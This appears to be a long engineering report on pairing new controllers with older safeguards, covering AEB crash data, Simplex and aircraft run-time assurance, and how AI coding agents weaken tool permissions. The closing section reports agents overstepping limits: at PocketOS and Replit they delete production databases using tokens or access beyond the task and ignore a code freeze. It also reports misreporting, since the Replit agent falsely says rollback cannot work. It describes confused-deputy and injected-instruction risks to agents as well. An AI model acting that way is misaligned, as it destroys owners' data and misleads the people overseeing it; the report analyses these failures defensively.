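The best large estimate of AEB's effect comes from *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (November 2025), a study by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA. Nine carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. The research organization MITRE, which does the analysis for PARTS, matched these records with police reports from 16 states. It found 7.7 million of the vehicles in crashes, including 2.1 million in crashes relevant to the features under study.

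Police reports do not record how far a car has traveled or how often it came close to crashing. The analysts therefore used the number of cars hit from behind as a measure of exposure to traffic. For cars with AEB, they divided the number that ran into the vehicle ahead by the number that were hit from behind. They did the same for cars without AEB and compared the two ratios. They then used a statistical model to adjust for differences such as driver age, weather, light, speed limit and model year.

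| Crashes | Reduction with AEB | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle ahead, all | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead, moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead, serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, any injury | 8.5% | 3.6–13.2% |
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, serious or fatal injury | 10.0% | 1.5–17.8% |

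As a backstop to human drivers, AEB fails to prevent about half of rear-end crashes and more than nine in ten crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. The reduction in rear-end crashes rose from 45.5 percent in 2015–17 models to 51.6 percent in 2021–23 models. PARTS found AEB less effective in the dark, in bad weather and on curves. An earlier PARTS study from the same data, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), found it less effective when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, bus or large truck.

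The confidence intervals for rear-end crashes are narrow because the sample is large, but they don't account for every source of error. The carmakers could say whether a car was built with AEB but not whether it was on at the time of the crash, so the estimates include cars whose drivers had turned it off. Adjustment can also change the estimates substantially. In the earlier study's raw counts, cars with pedestrian AEB hit pedestrians and cyclists about 26 percent less often, relative to the comparison crashes, but the reduction was 9 percent after adjustment.

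The comparison crashes could also introduce bias. If false activations cause other drivers to run into cars with AEB, those cars will seem to have had more exposure to traffic than they did, and AEB will seem more effective than it is. PARTS considers the comparison sound and cites a check against actual mileage.

IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes a more recent, narrower study, in which the Highway Loss Data Institute analyzed insurance claims for 2015–23 Mazdas. According to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026), cars whose only driver assistance feature was AEB had 13 percent fewer property damage claims. Those claims arise from many kinds of crash that AEB is not meant to prevent, which probably explains most of the gap between 13 percent and 49 percent.

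### Why the crash data don't settle AEB's value beneath an ADS

The crashes in these studies happened mostly because people looked away, followed too closely or reacted late. Many were probably easy for AEB to prevent, such as those where a car braked in plain view of a distracted driver. An automated driving system (ADS) does not get distracted, so it should avoid most of those crashes without AEB. Its remaining crashes are likely to involve scenes that are hard for sensors and software, where AEB is weaker too. AEB might therefore prevent well under half of an ADS's rear-end crashes.

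Other differences could raise or lower the figure. Every car with AEB in the PARTS data also had a collision warning, so part of the benefit came from drivers who heard it and braked. A driverless car would not get that part of the benefit because it has no driver to warn. But an ADS may fail in an otherwise easy scene because of a software fault, as the Therac-25 did when an operator made an ordinary correction to a form. A separate AEB system with its own sensors could then help more than it does with human drivers.

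The crash data also do not measure problems caused by running the two systems together, because they come from cars with human drivers, who do not send electronic braking commands that conflict with AEB's or transmit on its radar frequencies. The studies do not count false activations either, so they cover only the benefit side of the break-even condition.

A direct estimate would require collecting many of an ADS's own failures and testing whether AEB would have caught each one. Volvo tested one such failure by simulating the Tempe crash.

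## How can a new controller and an old safeguard run together, and when must one be switched off?

A new controller and an old safeguard can usually run together if the safeguard acts only after the controller has clearly failed and can then override it. Engineers give four reasons for disabling a safeguard in a physical machine. It may compete with the controller for the same actuator, its sensors may interfere with the controller's, it may activate when there is no danger, or it may block something the new function has to do. Each of these problems has a known remedy. Until engineers apply it, one of the two systems may have to stay off, but that can be the new controller. Switching off the safeguard instead is defensible only if a tested, independent replacement does the same job.

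### Two commands for one actuator

Suppose a car's new driving software requests gentle braking just as its automatic emergency braking (AEB) requests full braking. A brake module built for one source of commands might act on whichever message arrived last and alternate between the two. Nobody has tested how the car would respond, and the engineer adding the software may have no way to change a supplier's module. Running both systems could then be more dangerous than running either one alone.

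The remedy is to arbitrate between the two systems' commands. For brakes, obeying the harder request works well because slowing down is nearly always safer. Arbitration is more difficult for aircraft controls because raising the nose keeps an airplane from hitting the ground but can cause a loss of control near a stall. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, a safety analysis led by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), distinguish filtering, switching and latched methods for such cases.

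| Method | What the actuator obeys | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Harder request wins | The stronger of two braking commands | Works only if one direction is nearly always safer |
| Switching | The safeguard alone, while the machine is near a limit | Control can pass back and forth abruptly |
| Latched switching | The safeguard alone, until a set condition is met | Can keep the controller out longer than necessary |
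| Filtering or blending | The controller's command, adjusted to stay within the limit | Needs a good model of the machine; opposite commands can cancel out |

The arbiter also has to sit between both systems and the actuator. If the safeguard's commands have to pass through the new controller, a fault in the controller can block them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a small rover, steered by a neural network, that avoids this problem. The network has no connection to the motors. It sends its requests to a separate, protected part of the computer, which runs the safety checks and commands the motors.

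A machine with several safeguards also needs a way to decide which of them is in control. NASA slides describe work on small drones that have functions for avoiding the ground, staying inside a permitted area and making forced landings, along with an architecture that coordinates which function commands the vehicle.

### Braking distances that keep the two apart

Arbitration matters less if the controller and the safeguard rarely give commands at the same time. Suppose a car is traveling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) toward a stopped vehicle. Braking from speed v at deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a, plus the distance covered before the brakes respond. The planner, the part of the driving software that chooses the car's path and speed, brakes comfortably at 3 m/s², so it starts braking 67 m away. With a backstop that brakes at 7 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay, the car travels 6 m during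 the delay and 29 m while stopping, so the backstop can wait until the car is 35 m away.

If the planner fails to brake, the backstop has 1.6 seconds to confirm the hazard while the car travels from the first point to the second. If the planner brakes, the car slows down and the backstop doesn't have to act until the car is closer to the hazard.

| Speed during planned braking (m/s) | Distance left (m) | Distance at which the backstop acts (m) |
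|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66.7 | 34.6 |
| 15 | 37.5 | 20.6 |
| 10 | 16.7 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The backstop would interrupt this planned stop only below about 3 m/s, and only because the planned stopping point is exactly at the other vehicle's bumper. If that point were a quarter of a meter short of the bumper, the backstop would not interrupt the stop at all.

This separation fails when the planner intends to swerve. A car that can accelerate sideways at 3 m/s² needs about 1.2 seconds to move over by 2 m, so at 20 m/s the planner could wait until it was 23 m from the obstacle. The backstop would brake at 35 m, before the swerve began, even though the swerve would have avoided the collision. Hard braking would also use up tire grip that the swerve needs. The conflict gets worse with speed, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed while swerving distance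 grows only in proportion to it. Ice causes a different problem, because if the road allows no more than 3 m/s² of braking, the backstop needs 73 m and has to act before the planner does.

Autoware, an open-source self-driving software package, partly addresses this with a braking module. Autoware Foundation's *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)* explains that the module runs while the car is driving itself and predicts the car's path in two ways. One prediction uses the driving software's plan, so it includes any intended swerve. The other uses the car's measured speed and rate of turn, so it can reveal a coming collision even when the plan is wrong.

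By default the module uses both the car's measured motion and its planned path. A late swerve could therefore still trigger the brakes, because the measured motion shows the car going straight until the swerve begins. Using only the planned path would avoid this but make the module depend on the planner. It may be better to require the planner to start any swerve before the car reaches the module's braking limit, so that the path based on measured motion already bends around the obstacle.

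Autoware's default settings show why engineers have to tune the two systems together. The defaults assume a one-second response, braking at 3 m/s² and a 2 m margin. At 20 m/s, these values give a trigger distance of 89 m from a stopped vehicle, which is well before a planner tuned for comfort would brake. But the predicted path extends only 1.5 seconds ahead, or 30 m at that speed, so the module would not treat the stopped vehicle as a target until the car was much too close to stop at 3 m/s². Users can separately set how hard the car actually brakes in an emergency, and the defaults make more sense for slow vehicles.

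### Sensors that interfere

Interference between sensors is in one way a better reason to switch a system off than conflicting commands are, because a rule for choosing between commands can't correct a false reading. If Uber's and Volvo's radars had distorted each other's readings, the car could have been less safe with both systems on than with either one alone.

Engineers can remedy the interference by separating the two systems, as Uber eventually did by moving its radars to another frequency. They can also give the safeguard a different kind of sensor, which reduces both interference and correlated faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes correlated faults as common in components that learn from data.

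The rover that Nesti and colleagues built has a camera and a lidar. Its safety functions use only the lidar, which measures distance directly, without a neural network to interpret its readings. The protected side of the computer reads the lidar and passes three distances to the neural network through memory that the network's side can read but not change. The controller can therefore use the safeguard's sensor without being able to corrupt its readings.

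However, the neural network and the safeguard are not fully separate, because the network steers by the same three lidar distances. The rover uses its camera only to recognize a printed code at the end of the course. A faulty lidar would give both the controller and the safeguard wrong distances.

### False activations

Enough harmful false activations can justify removing a safeguard, as the break-even arithmetic shows. Fighter aircraft are an extreme case because their pilots fly low and dive toward the ground on purpose. A system that pulled up whenever the ground was near would make the aircraft useless for much of its work.

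The US Air Force nevertheless has such a system on its F-16s, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which AFRL, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists its three requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
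2. Do not interfere. Pilots must still be able to fly low, use weapons against ground targets, maneuver in combat and fly in close formation.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

Recovering the aircraft is the main purpose of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, but it is the system's lowest priority. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovery. This order makes sense if pilots would turn off a more protective system.

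Auto GCAS meets the second requirement by waiting to intervene. It continually predicts the aircraft's path from its position and altitude and compares the path with a stored map of the terrain. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the recovery starts the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground, and the system then returns control to the pilot. The backstop that waits until 35 m works on the same principle. Auto GCAS needs an accurate position and map to tell a deliberate low pass from a crash.

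Accounts differ on how much control the pilot keeps during an automatic recovery. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* mentions a pilot override, while a speaker on Aviation Week's podcast *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* says the system briefly locks the pilot out. In one recovery that prevented a crash, a student who had passed out in a hard turn regained consciousness partway through and pulled harder, so the system seems to accept at least some pilot input.

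In tests that ended in 2010, AFRL recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. The Air Force has used the system since 2014. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch said it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). Aviation Week reports that the US Navy is also about to install it on two types of jet.

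These saves are strong evidence that a late-acting safeguard can work. AFRL's claim that the system can prevent 98 percent of such crashes is harder to judge, because a count of saves leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent and the times it activated needlessly. Incomplete data had already delayed the program once. The Air Force halted it in the 1990s, and a later reviewer, Colonel Pete Mapes, found that the accident study lacked the flying hours needed to calculate accident rates. After adding them, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, a finding that helped revive the program.

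Better sensing can also reduce false activations. For example, Autoware's module ignores isolated lidar points and objects below a minimum height. But some fixes make the safeguard less independent. The path that Autoware predicts from measured motion can leave the lane and cause needless stops. Engineers can shorten that path, but in sharp turns the module then relies mostly on the driving software's planned path.

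Engineers can also run a safeguard without letting it act. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 2015 Air Force test, Have Raider, in which an automatic system for avoiding midair collisions recorded when it would have intervened but did not act, and a safety pilot was responsible for avoiding the other aircraft. Engineers can use such a trial to measure false activations before they do harm, provided that someone else supplies the protection during the trial.

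### A function that must act where the safeguard forbids it

Sometimes the safeguard blocks the action the new function is designed to take. On the 737 MAX, the column cutout would have blocked MCAS whenever MCAS was needed. Neither better sensors nor a rule that always gave priority to the cutout could have resolved this conflict.

The remedy is to let the new function bypass the safeguard but limit when, how long and how far it can act, so that another layer can still overcome it if it acts wrongly. Boeing's repair capped the total movement MCAS could command at what the pilots could counteract with the column. Such a cap has to cover both single and repeated activations, and it should not depend on the sensor reading that triggers the function.

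Sometimes engineers can change the safeguard's limit instead of switching the safeguard off. A fixed minimum altitude would protect an F-16 from hitting the ground but would also forbid low-level flying. Auto GCAS instead uses a limit that depends on where the aircraft is heading and whether it can still pull up. The pilot can then use most of the airspace that a fixed minimum would close. This safeguard needs much more computation than an altitude check and is harder to verify.

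### The Simplex architecture

Simplex is a general design for running a complex controller above a simple safeguard. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described it in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation Sha supervised, calls it a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slide presentation of Sha's paper, gives the paper's main conclusion that reliability depends less on how diverse the components are than on having a simple, reliable core.

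Simplex is a form of run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor checks a complex controller while it operates and intervenes near a safety limit. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* presents it as an alternative to showing at the design stage that a complex function is safe. This alternative is attractive for learned controllers because conventional testing of an autonomous control system could take hundreds of billions of hours, according to an estimate cited by Hobbs and colleagues.

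Nesti and colleagues used Simplex to balance a pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a motor-driven arm. A small neural network normally keeps the pole upright, and four parts work together to catch its mistakes.

The monitor checks the angles and speeds of the arm and pole every 2 milliseconds. It also checks whether the neural network has sent a new command, so a frozen program counts as a failure.

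The safety limit marks the edge of what the backup controller can recover from, which comes well before the pole falls. The researchers estimated this recoverable region as an ellipsoid:

xᵀPx < 1

Here x is a list of the four angles and speeds, measured from the balanced position, and P is a matrix that sets the ellipsoid's shape. The result is 0 when the pole is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region.

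Under the switching rule, the backup takes over when the number reaches 1 and hands control back only after the number falls below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the controllers from alternating rapidly.

The backup controller uses a standard formula to adjust the motor in proportion to the error. It only has to bring the pole back to balance, not match everything the advanced controller can do. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. A car's backup might only be able to brake to a stop, even if the main controller can drive across a city.

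When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the neural network began to lose control of it, and the backup restored the balance and returned control to the network. The monitor measures only the current state, which leaves a gap in the safety argument. One bad command could carry the pole from inside the recoverable region to beyond recovery before the next check, so the monitor should also predict the next state. The researchers left out this prediction because computing time was short and their estimate of the region was cautious, and they never saw the problem in their experiments. The slowest exchange with the neural network took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

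The rover needed a different kind of limit, because the researchers could not easily write equations for every obstacle in a corridor. They defined three zones by distance from the nearest obstacle. The first two cap the rover's speed at 1.5 and 1 m/s, and the third stops it until a person allows it to continue. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command came within a tenth of a second. In another test, the researchers simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The zone limits slowed the rover where necessary, and it finished the course without a collision.

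The researchers made the side zones smaller than the front one because the corridor was only about 2 m wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. They considered this safe because the network normally commands no more than 1 m/s. But the side protection then relies partly on the controller behaving normally, which a backstop should not do.

### AI-flown tests on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight software, including AI pilots. Hobbs and colleagues describe its protections in analyzing a proposed test where a neural network would fly it into formation with another aircraft. A run-time assurance system would adjust the network's commands to avoid collisions and keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. The X-62A also has safety trips, which confine experiments to part of the F-16's normal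 range of flight conditions. If an experiment crosses a limit, the trips turn off both the network and the run-time assurance system and restore ordinary F-16 handling. A safety pilot can take over at any time, and the limits leave the pilot room to recover.

On the X-62A, exceeding a limit turns off the experimental controller and returns the aircraft to its familiar handling. In Uber's test car, by contrast, engaging the experimental controller turned off the factory safeguard.

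AI agents piloted the X-62A on 12 test flights in December 2022. An official quoted by AFRL said the safety trip system was key to speeding up the tests, because engineers could change an agent after one flight and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems. This is a practical argument for keeping an independent safeguard during development, since engineers can then change the controller without having to prove the whole aircraft safe again.

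The agents later flew dogfights against a crewed F-16. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that engineers added rules against overloading the airframe before the live flights, because the earlier simulations had not included them. Shield AI, which took part, mentions criteria for breaking off a fight in *Autonomy for the World*, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the safety pilots could disengage the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights. The flights are therefore good evidence of how the AI behaved, but they provide little evidence of how well the pilots would have intervened if needed.

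The Air Force has since expanded these experiments. DefenseScoop (2026) reports on an X-62A demonstration that moves toward AI control of several sensors and air vehicles. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) describes flight tests of other F-16s adapted for AI, with a person supervising.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a less abrupt safeguard on the X-62A. A switch to a backup maneuver is safe but interrupts whatever the aircraft was doing, which is a serious drawback if useful work takes place close to the limit. Their system, Guardrails, blends the two commands instead:

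command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The software repeatedly simulates the backup maneuver, a level turn through 180 degrees, and finds the aircraft's smallest safety margin, h, during the turn. It then sets λ = e^(−βh), where β determines how quickly control shifts. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally, but it rises to 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control.

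In September 2024, Guardrails completed 14 test points over five flights, while a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, g-force and position. In one test, the pilot pushed against a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. The pilot kept partial control throughout and could steer freely away from either limit.

The g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the software restricted the commanded force and the aircraft slightly overshot the command. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. A stronger response from the backup would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control. Guardrails also intervened earlier than necessary near the floor. Its mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a point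 and ignores wind, so the flights provide important additional evidence.

The tests used a human pilot, and a neural network might push against the limits in ways a person would not. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related safeguard with a neural network controller, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. It is too early to assume that blending works as well with a learned controller in real flight as it did with a test pilot.

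### When switching off is defensible

If the two systems can't yet run together safely, engineers should normally hold back the new controller, because the machine already works without it. An exception is when the safeguard itself malfunctions, as Tesla's emergency braking did in 2021. In other cases, switching off the safeguard is defensible if its replacement meets four conditions.

The replacement has to cover every situation the old safeguard responded to. Engineers should list these situations, including accidents the safeguard could only make less severe. Uber's software did not brake hard to lessen a collision it could not prevent, so it would have failed this condition even with perfect sensors. Covering other dangers does not make up for missing one on the list unless engineers can show that the total harm falls.

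Engineers also have to test the replacement on those demands, preferably ones produced by the controller's own failures. If it handles 29 in a row, they can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than one in ten. To be equally confident that it misses fewer than one in 100, they need 299 in a row. These figures assume that the tests fairly sample the failures that will occur in use, so repeating one easy case 299 times proves very little. Tests should also include deliberate attempts to defeat the replacement, as the Guardrails flights did.

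The replacement safeguard must not fail for the same reasons as the controller, so it needs more than separate sensors. Nesti and colleagues ran their controller and safeguard on one chip and used software to isolate them from each other. This protects the safeguard if the neural network's program crashes or is attacked, but not if the chip fails.

Finally, the old safeguard has to come back on when the replacement fails. The safest arrangement is to leave the old safeguard on by default and have the replacement hold it off with a regular signal. If the signal stops, the safeguard comes back on without the controller having to detect the failure. This has to happen quickly, since in the braking example only 1.6 seconds separate the last moment the planner can brake comfortably from the backstop's limit. A regular signal shows that a computer is running, but not that it has interpreted the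 scene correctly, so this arrangement can't make up for a replacement that shares the controller's blind spots.

To meet this last condition, the old safeguard has to stay installed, powered and tested. Switching it off therefore saves little money or weight, and the main reason left for doing so is an unresolved conflict between the two systems.

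## How does an AI agent weaken the permissions of the tools beneath it?

An AI agent weakens permissions mainly by using a person's full access through interfaces that lack the confirmation steps and delays the person would normally face. Users also switch off the agent's approval prompts so it can work unattended. In three incidents in 2025 and 2026, agents deleted live databases. One agent bypassed a working safeguard and one user had turned off a safeguard himself, but several of the safeguards people relied on had never existed. All three owners recovered their data.

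### How ordinary software limits damage

Suppose a small company rents a database from a hosting service, and an employee wants to delete an old test copy. Several protections help prevent a mistake by the employee from damaging the live data customers use.

The agent needs a credential, a secret that proves who is calling and what the caller may do. Programs use credentials called tokens, and a careful service lets customers limit what each token covers. The hosting company Railway has four levels, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The broadest token gives access to everything in a customer's account. Narrower ones cover one workspace or one project, and a project token can be restricted to a single environment, such as production (the live system) or staging (a rehearsal copy). The fourth level, OAuth, lets a person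 grant particular permissions to an outside application.

If the employee picks the wrong database, Railway's website asks for confirmation, then waits 48 hours before deleting it. Anyone with access can cancel during that time. Confirmation and delay protect against different mistakes. Someone who has mixed up two databases will probably confirm the deletion, because they still believe they chose the right one. The delay still helps if somebody notices within two days that the live data is about to be deleted, so it is closer to an independent safety layer.

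Many organizations also require a second person to approve changes to production, and services log which credential made each request. Logs can't prevent the first deletion, but the company can use them to find the credential responsible and cancel it before it is used to delete anything else.

### What changes when an agent uses the tools

The easiest way to run a coding agent is to start it on an employee's computer under the employee's login. The agent can then open any file the employee can open, including files that contain tokens, and a service that receives one of those tokens treats the agent as the employee. Most people have much more access than any one task requires. This is tolerable when a person uses a small part of that access each day and knows roughly what the rest is for, but an agent that gets stuck on a task may try any of it.

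Agents also tend to skip the website and send requests directly through the application programming interface (API) that most services provide for programs. Designers often leave confirmation dialogs out of an API because a script can't consider the question. Abdelwahab describes Railway's API as a simple contract in which the caller proves its identity and requests an action, and the action runs. Customers' deployment scripts depend on that. Omitting confirmation was reasonable for scripts because a programmer writes and tests a script beforehand, and it then does the same thing every time. An agent has a script's speed and access, but it composes its requests as it goes, so nobody has checked the one it is about to send.

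The makers of agents partly restore the missing dialog by having the agent ask its user before it acts. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can set when it must ask, and that some let it run without asking to save time. Almost every prompt concerns a harmless action, so users experience the prompts as false activations. If an agent asked 200 times a day and each answer took 15 seconds, the user would spend 50 minutes answering and would have to stay at the desk all day. People who leave the prompts on may stop reading them, which removes nearly as much protection as turning them off. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that colleagues rely on AI so heavily that they have essentially stopped reviewing its code.

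A second reviewer is useful because another person may not make the same mistake. An agent can write a change, judge whether it is safe, carry it out and report on the result. If it misidentifies the test database at the start, the error affects all four steps. This is a common-cause failure, and using another copy of the same model as a reviewer may not prevent it.

Logs also become less useful. When an agent uses an employee's token, the log shows the employee rather than the agent. If several people share one agent, or their agents all reach a service through the same intermediary program, the log may show only that agent or program.

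### The confused deputy

An intermediary that has more authority than the person it serves can be led to misuse that authority. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can execute. The compiler kept statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory, according to a summary published by EPFL, a Swiss university. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the billing file, which customers had no permission to change, and the compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging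 output.

Every check worked as designed. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so the operating system allowed it. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, *The Confused Deputy*, attribute the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It could write to the customer's files on the customer's behalf and to system files on the company's behalf, and the check did not distinguish between the two sources.

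Hardy's remedy is to use capabilities. A capability works like a key that both identifies a file and grants access to it. To send output to the billing file, a customer would have had to give the compiler a key to that file, which customers did not have.

An agent can easily end up in the compiler's position. Suppose a company gives a shared assistant access to its whole personnel database so that it can answer everyone's questions, and an employee asks for a colleague's salary. The database checks the assistant's permissions and allows the request, although it would have refused the same request from the employee's own account. Unless the database also checks who is asking, only the assistant's judgment protects the salary data. The request may not even come from an employee, because agents read emails and web pages that can contain instructions.

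The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. An agent using MCP reaches a tool through an intermediary program called an MCP server. MCP's security guidance lists the confused deputy first among the attacks it describes, and warns that attackers can exploit servers that act as proxies for other companies' services.

In token passthrough, an intermediary accepts whatever token the agent presents and forwards it to the service behind. The Model Context Protocol specification prohibits this by requiring a server to accept only tokens intended for it. If the server then calls another service, it has to use a separate token for that service.

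Passthrough leaves each side relying on a check that the other may not have made. According to the specification, the service behind the MCP server may wrongly treat the token as if it came from that server, or assume that the server has validated it. NHIMG, which publishes on the security of machine credentials, adds that a server unable to prove which client requested an operation is relying on inherited trust. After an accident, such a server also can't help anyone work out whose agent was responsible.

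These rules prevent identities from being confused, but they do not narrow anyone's access. A server can follow all of them and still delete a database if the user has given it permission. The rules also do not help when an agent finds a token in a file and calls a service's API directly, because no MCP server is involved.

### PocketOS and the missing delay

An agent did this at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Both the customer and the hosting company published accounts, so this case is better documented than most. But like the others in this section, it was reported by the people and companies involved, who had reputations or possible legal claims at stake. The cases became public because something dramatic went wrong, and the people reporting them had no count of the sessions in which nothing did. The cases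 therefore show how safeguards can fail, but not how often.

The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion happened on a Friday afternoon and that April 23, 2026 was the day before, so the deletion happened on April 24. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* confirms that Crane published his account that Saturday.

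PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which Crane describes as the flagship model at the time. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when a credential did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single request to Railway's API, which deleted the production database in nine seconds.

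On Railway's website, the same deletion would have required confirmation and a 48-hour wait, but the API had neither step. An engineering post by Abdelwahab explains that Railway had built the delay before the incident. Someone replying for Railway made the same point in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a forum thread started by a customer, sungkhum. Abdelwahab wrote that the agent "just skipped past" the protections by calling an older interface directly.

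Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, but concedes that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required. Another customer in the forum thread also wished for scoped keys, so the narrower tokens seem to have been easy to miss. As Abdelwahab describes them, project tokens limit where a token works but not what it can do there. One restricted to staging could not have deleted the production volume, but one made for managing production domains perhaps could have.

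Wiping the volume also deleted its backups, consistent with the Railway documentation that Crane quotes. The newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. Crane restored it and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while drivers arrived to collect cars that the system had no record of.

Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had recovered the missing data by Monday, April 27. According to Abdelwahab, the company keeps offsite "disaster backups" whether or not a customer has set up any backups, and the API request had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. It is unclear from Abdelwahab's account which copies the data came from. Either way, PocketOS went more than a day without knowing whether those copies existed. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API. Meirelon's support thread *Detached volumes can't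 be deleted* shows the delay holding back deletions requested through the API and the command line.

Afterwards, Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had broken its safety rules and had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This reply is weak evidence about the cause, although Crane treats it as a confession. A language model asked to explain itself writes a plausible explanation from the record of the conversation, and nobody can check the motive it gives. The rule the agent quoted concerned destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code, so it did not literally cover a storage volume. Crane's more important point is that such rules are advisory. Railway's API had no access to them and would have accepted the request whatever they prohibited.

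### Replit's unenforced code freeze

Replit lets people without programming experience build apps by describing them to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was nine days into building one when the agent deleted the production database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. At an established company, this usually involves locking the system that releases new code. Lemkin's freeze consisted of instructions to the agent, which SaaStr says he repeated eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr concluded that Replit's design made a true freeze "simply impossible" to enforce.

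The agent also worked directly on live data. After some of its database queries returned nothing, it ran commands that erased the records. Lemkin's team had not realized that the app used one database for both development and live customers. In a post reproduced by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had started rolling out automatic separation of development and production databases. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now changes only a development database and, for most apps, reads production data through a read-only copy.

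Replit's rollback function, which could return a project to an earlier state, limited the damage. The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback could not restore it. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and reported, in a post quoted by LatestLY, that "the rollback did work." Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, but Lemkin's own post from the time is the better source. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already said a rollback covers database changes. SaaStr blames the false answer partly on the agent's lack of access to that documentation.

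The rollback therefore still worked after the agent's mistake, but it nearly went unused because the agent then wrongly said the data could not be recovered. Lemkin was relying on the agent both to operate the database and to tell him how to repair it, and anyone who believed the agent would have given up on the data.

### Grigorev's deleted course platform

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses in data engineering and related subjects. On the night of February 26, 2026, Claude Code deleted the platform that stored two and a half years of students' work. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev blames himself.

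He managed the platform with Terraform, a program that builds cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists everything it manages. Its "plan" command shows the changes it would make, "apply" makes them, and "destroy" deletes everything on the list. A person is supposed to read the plan before any changes are made.

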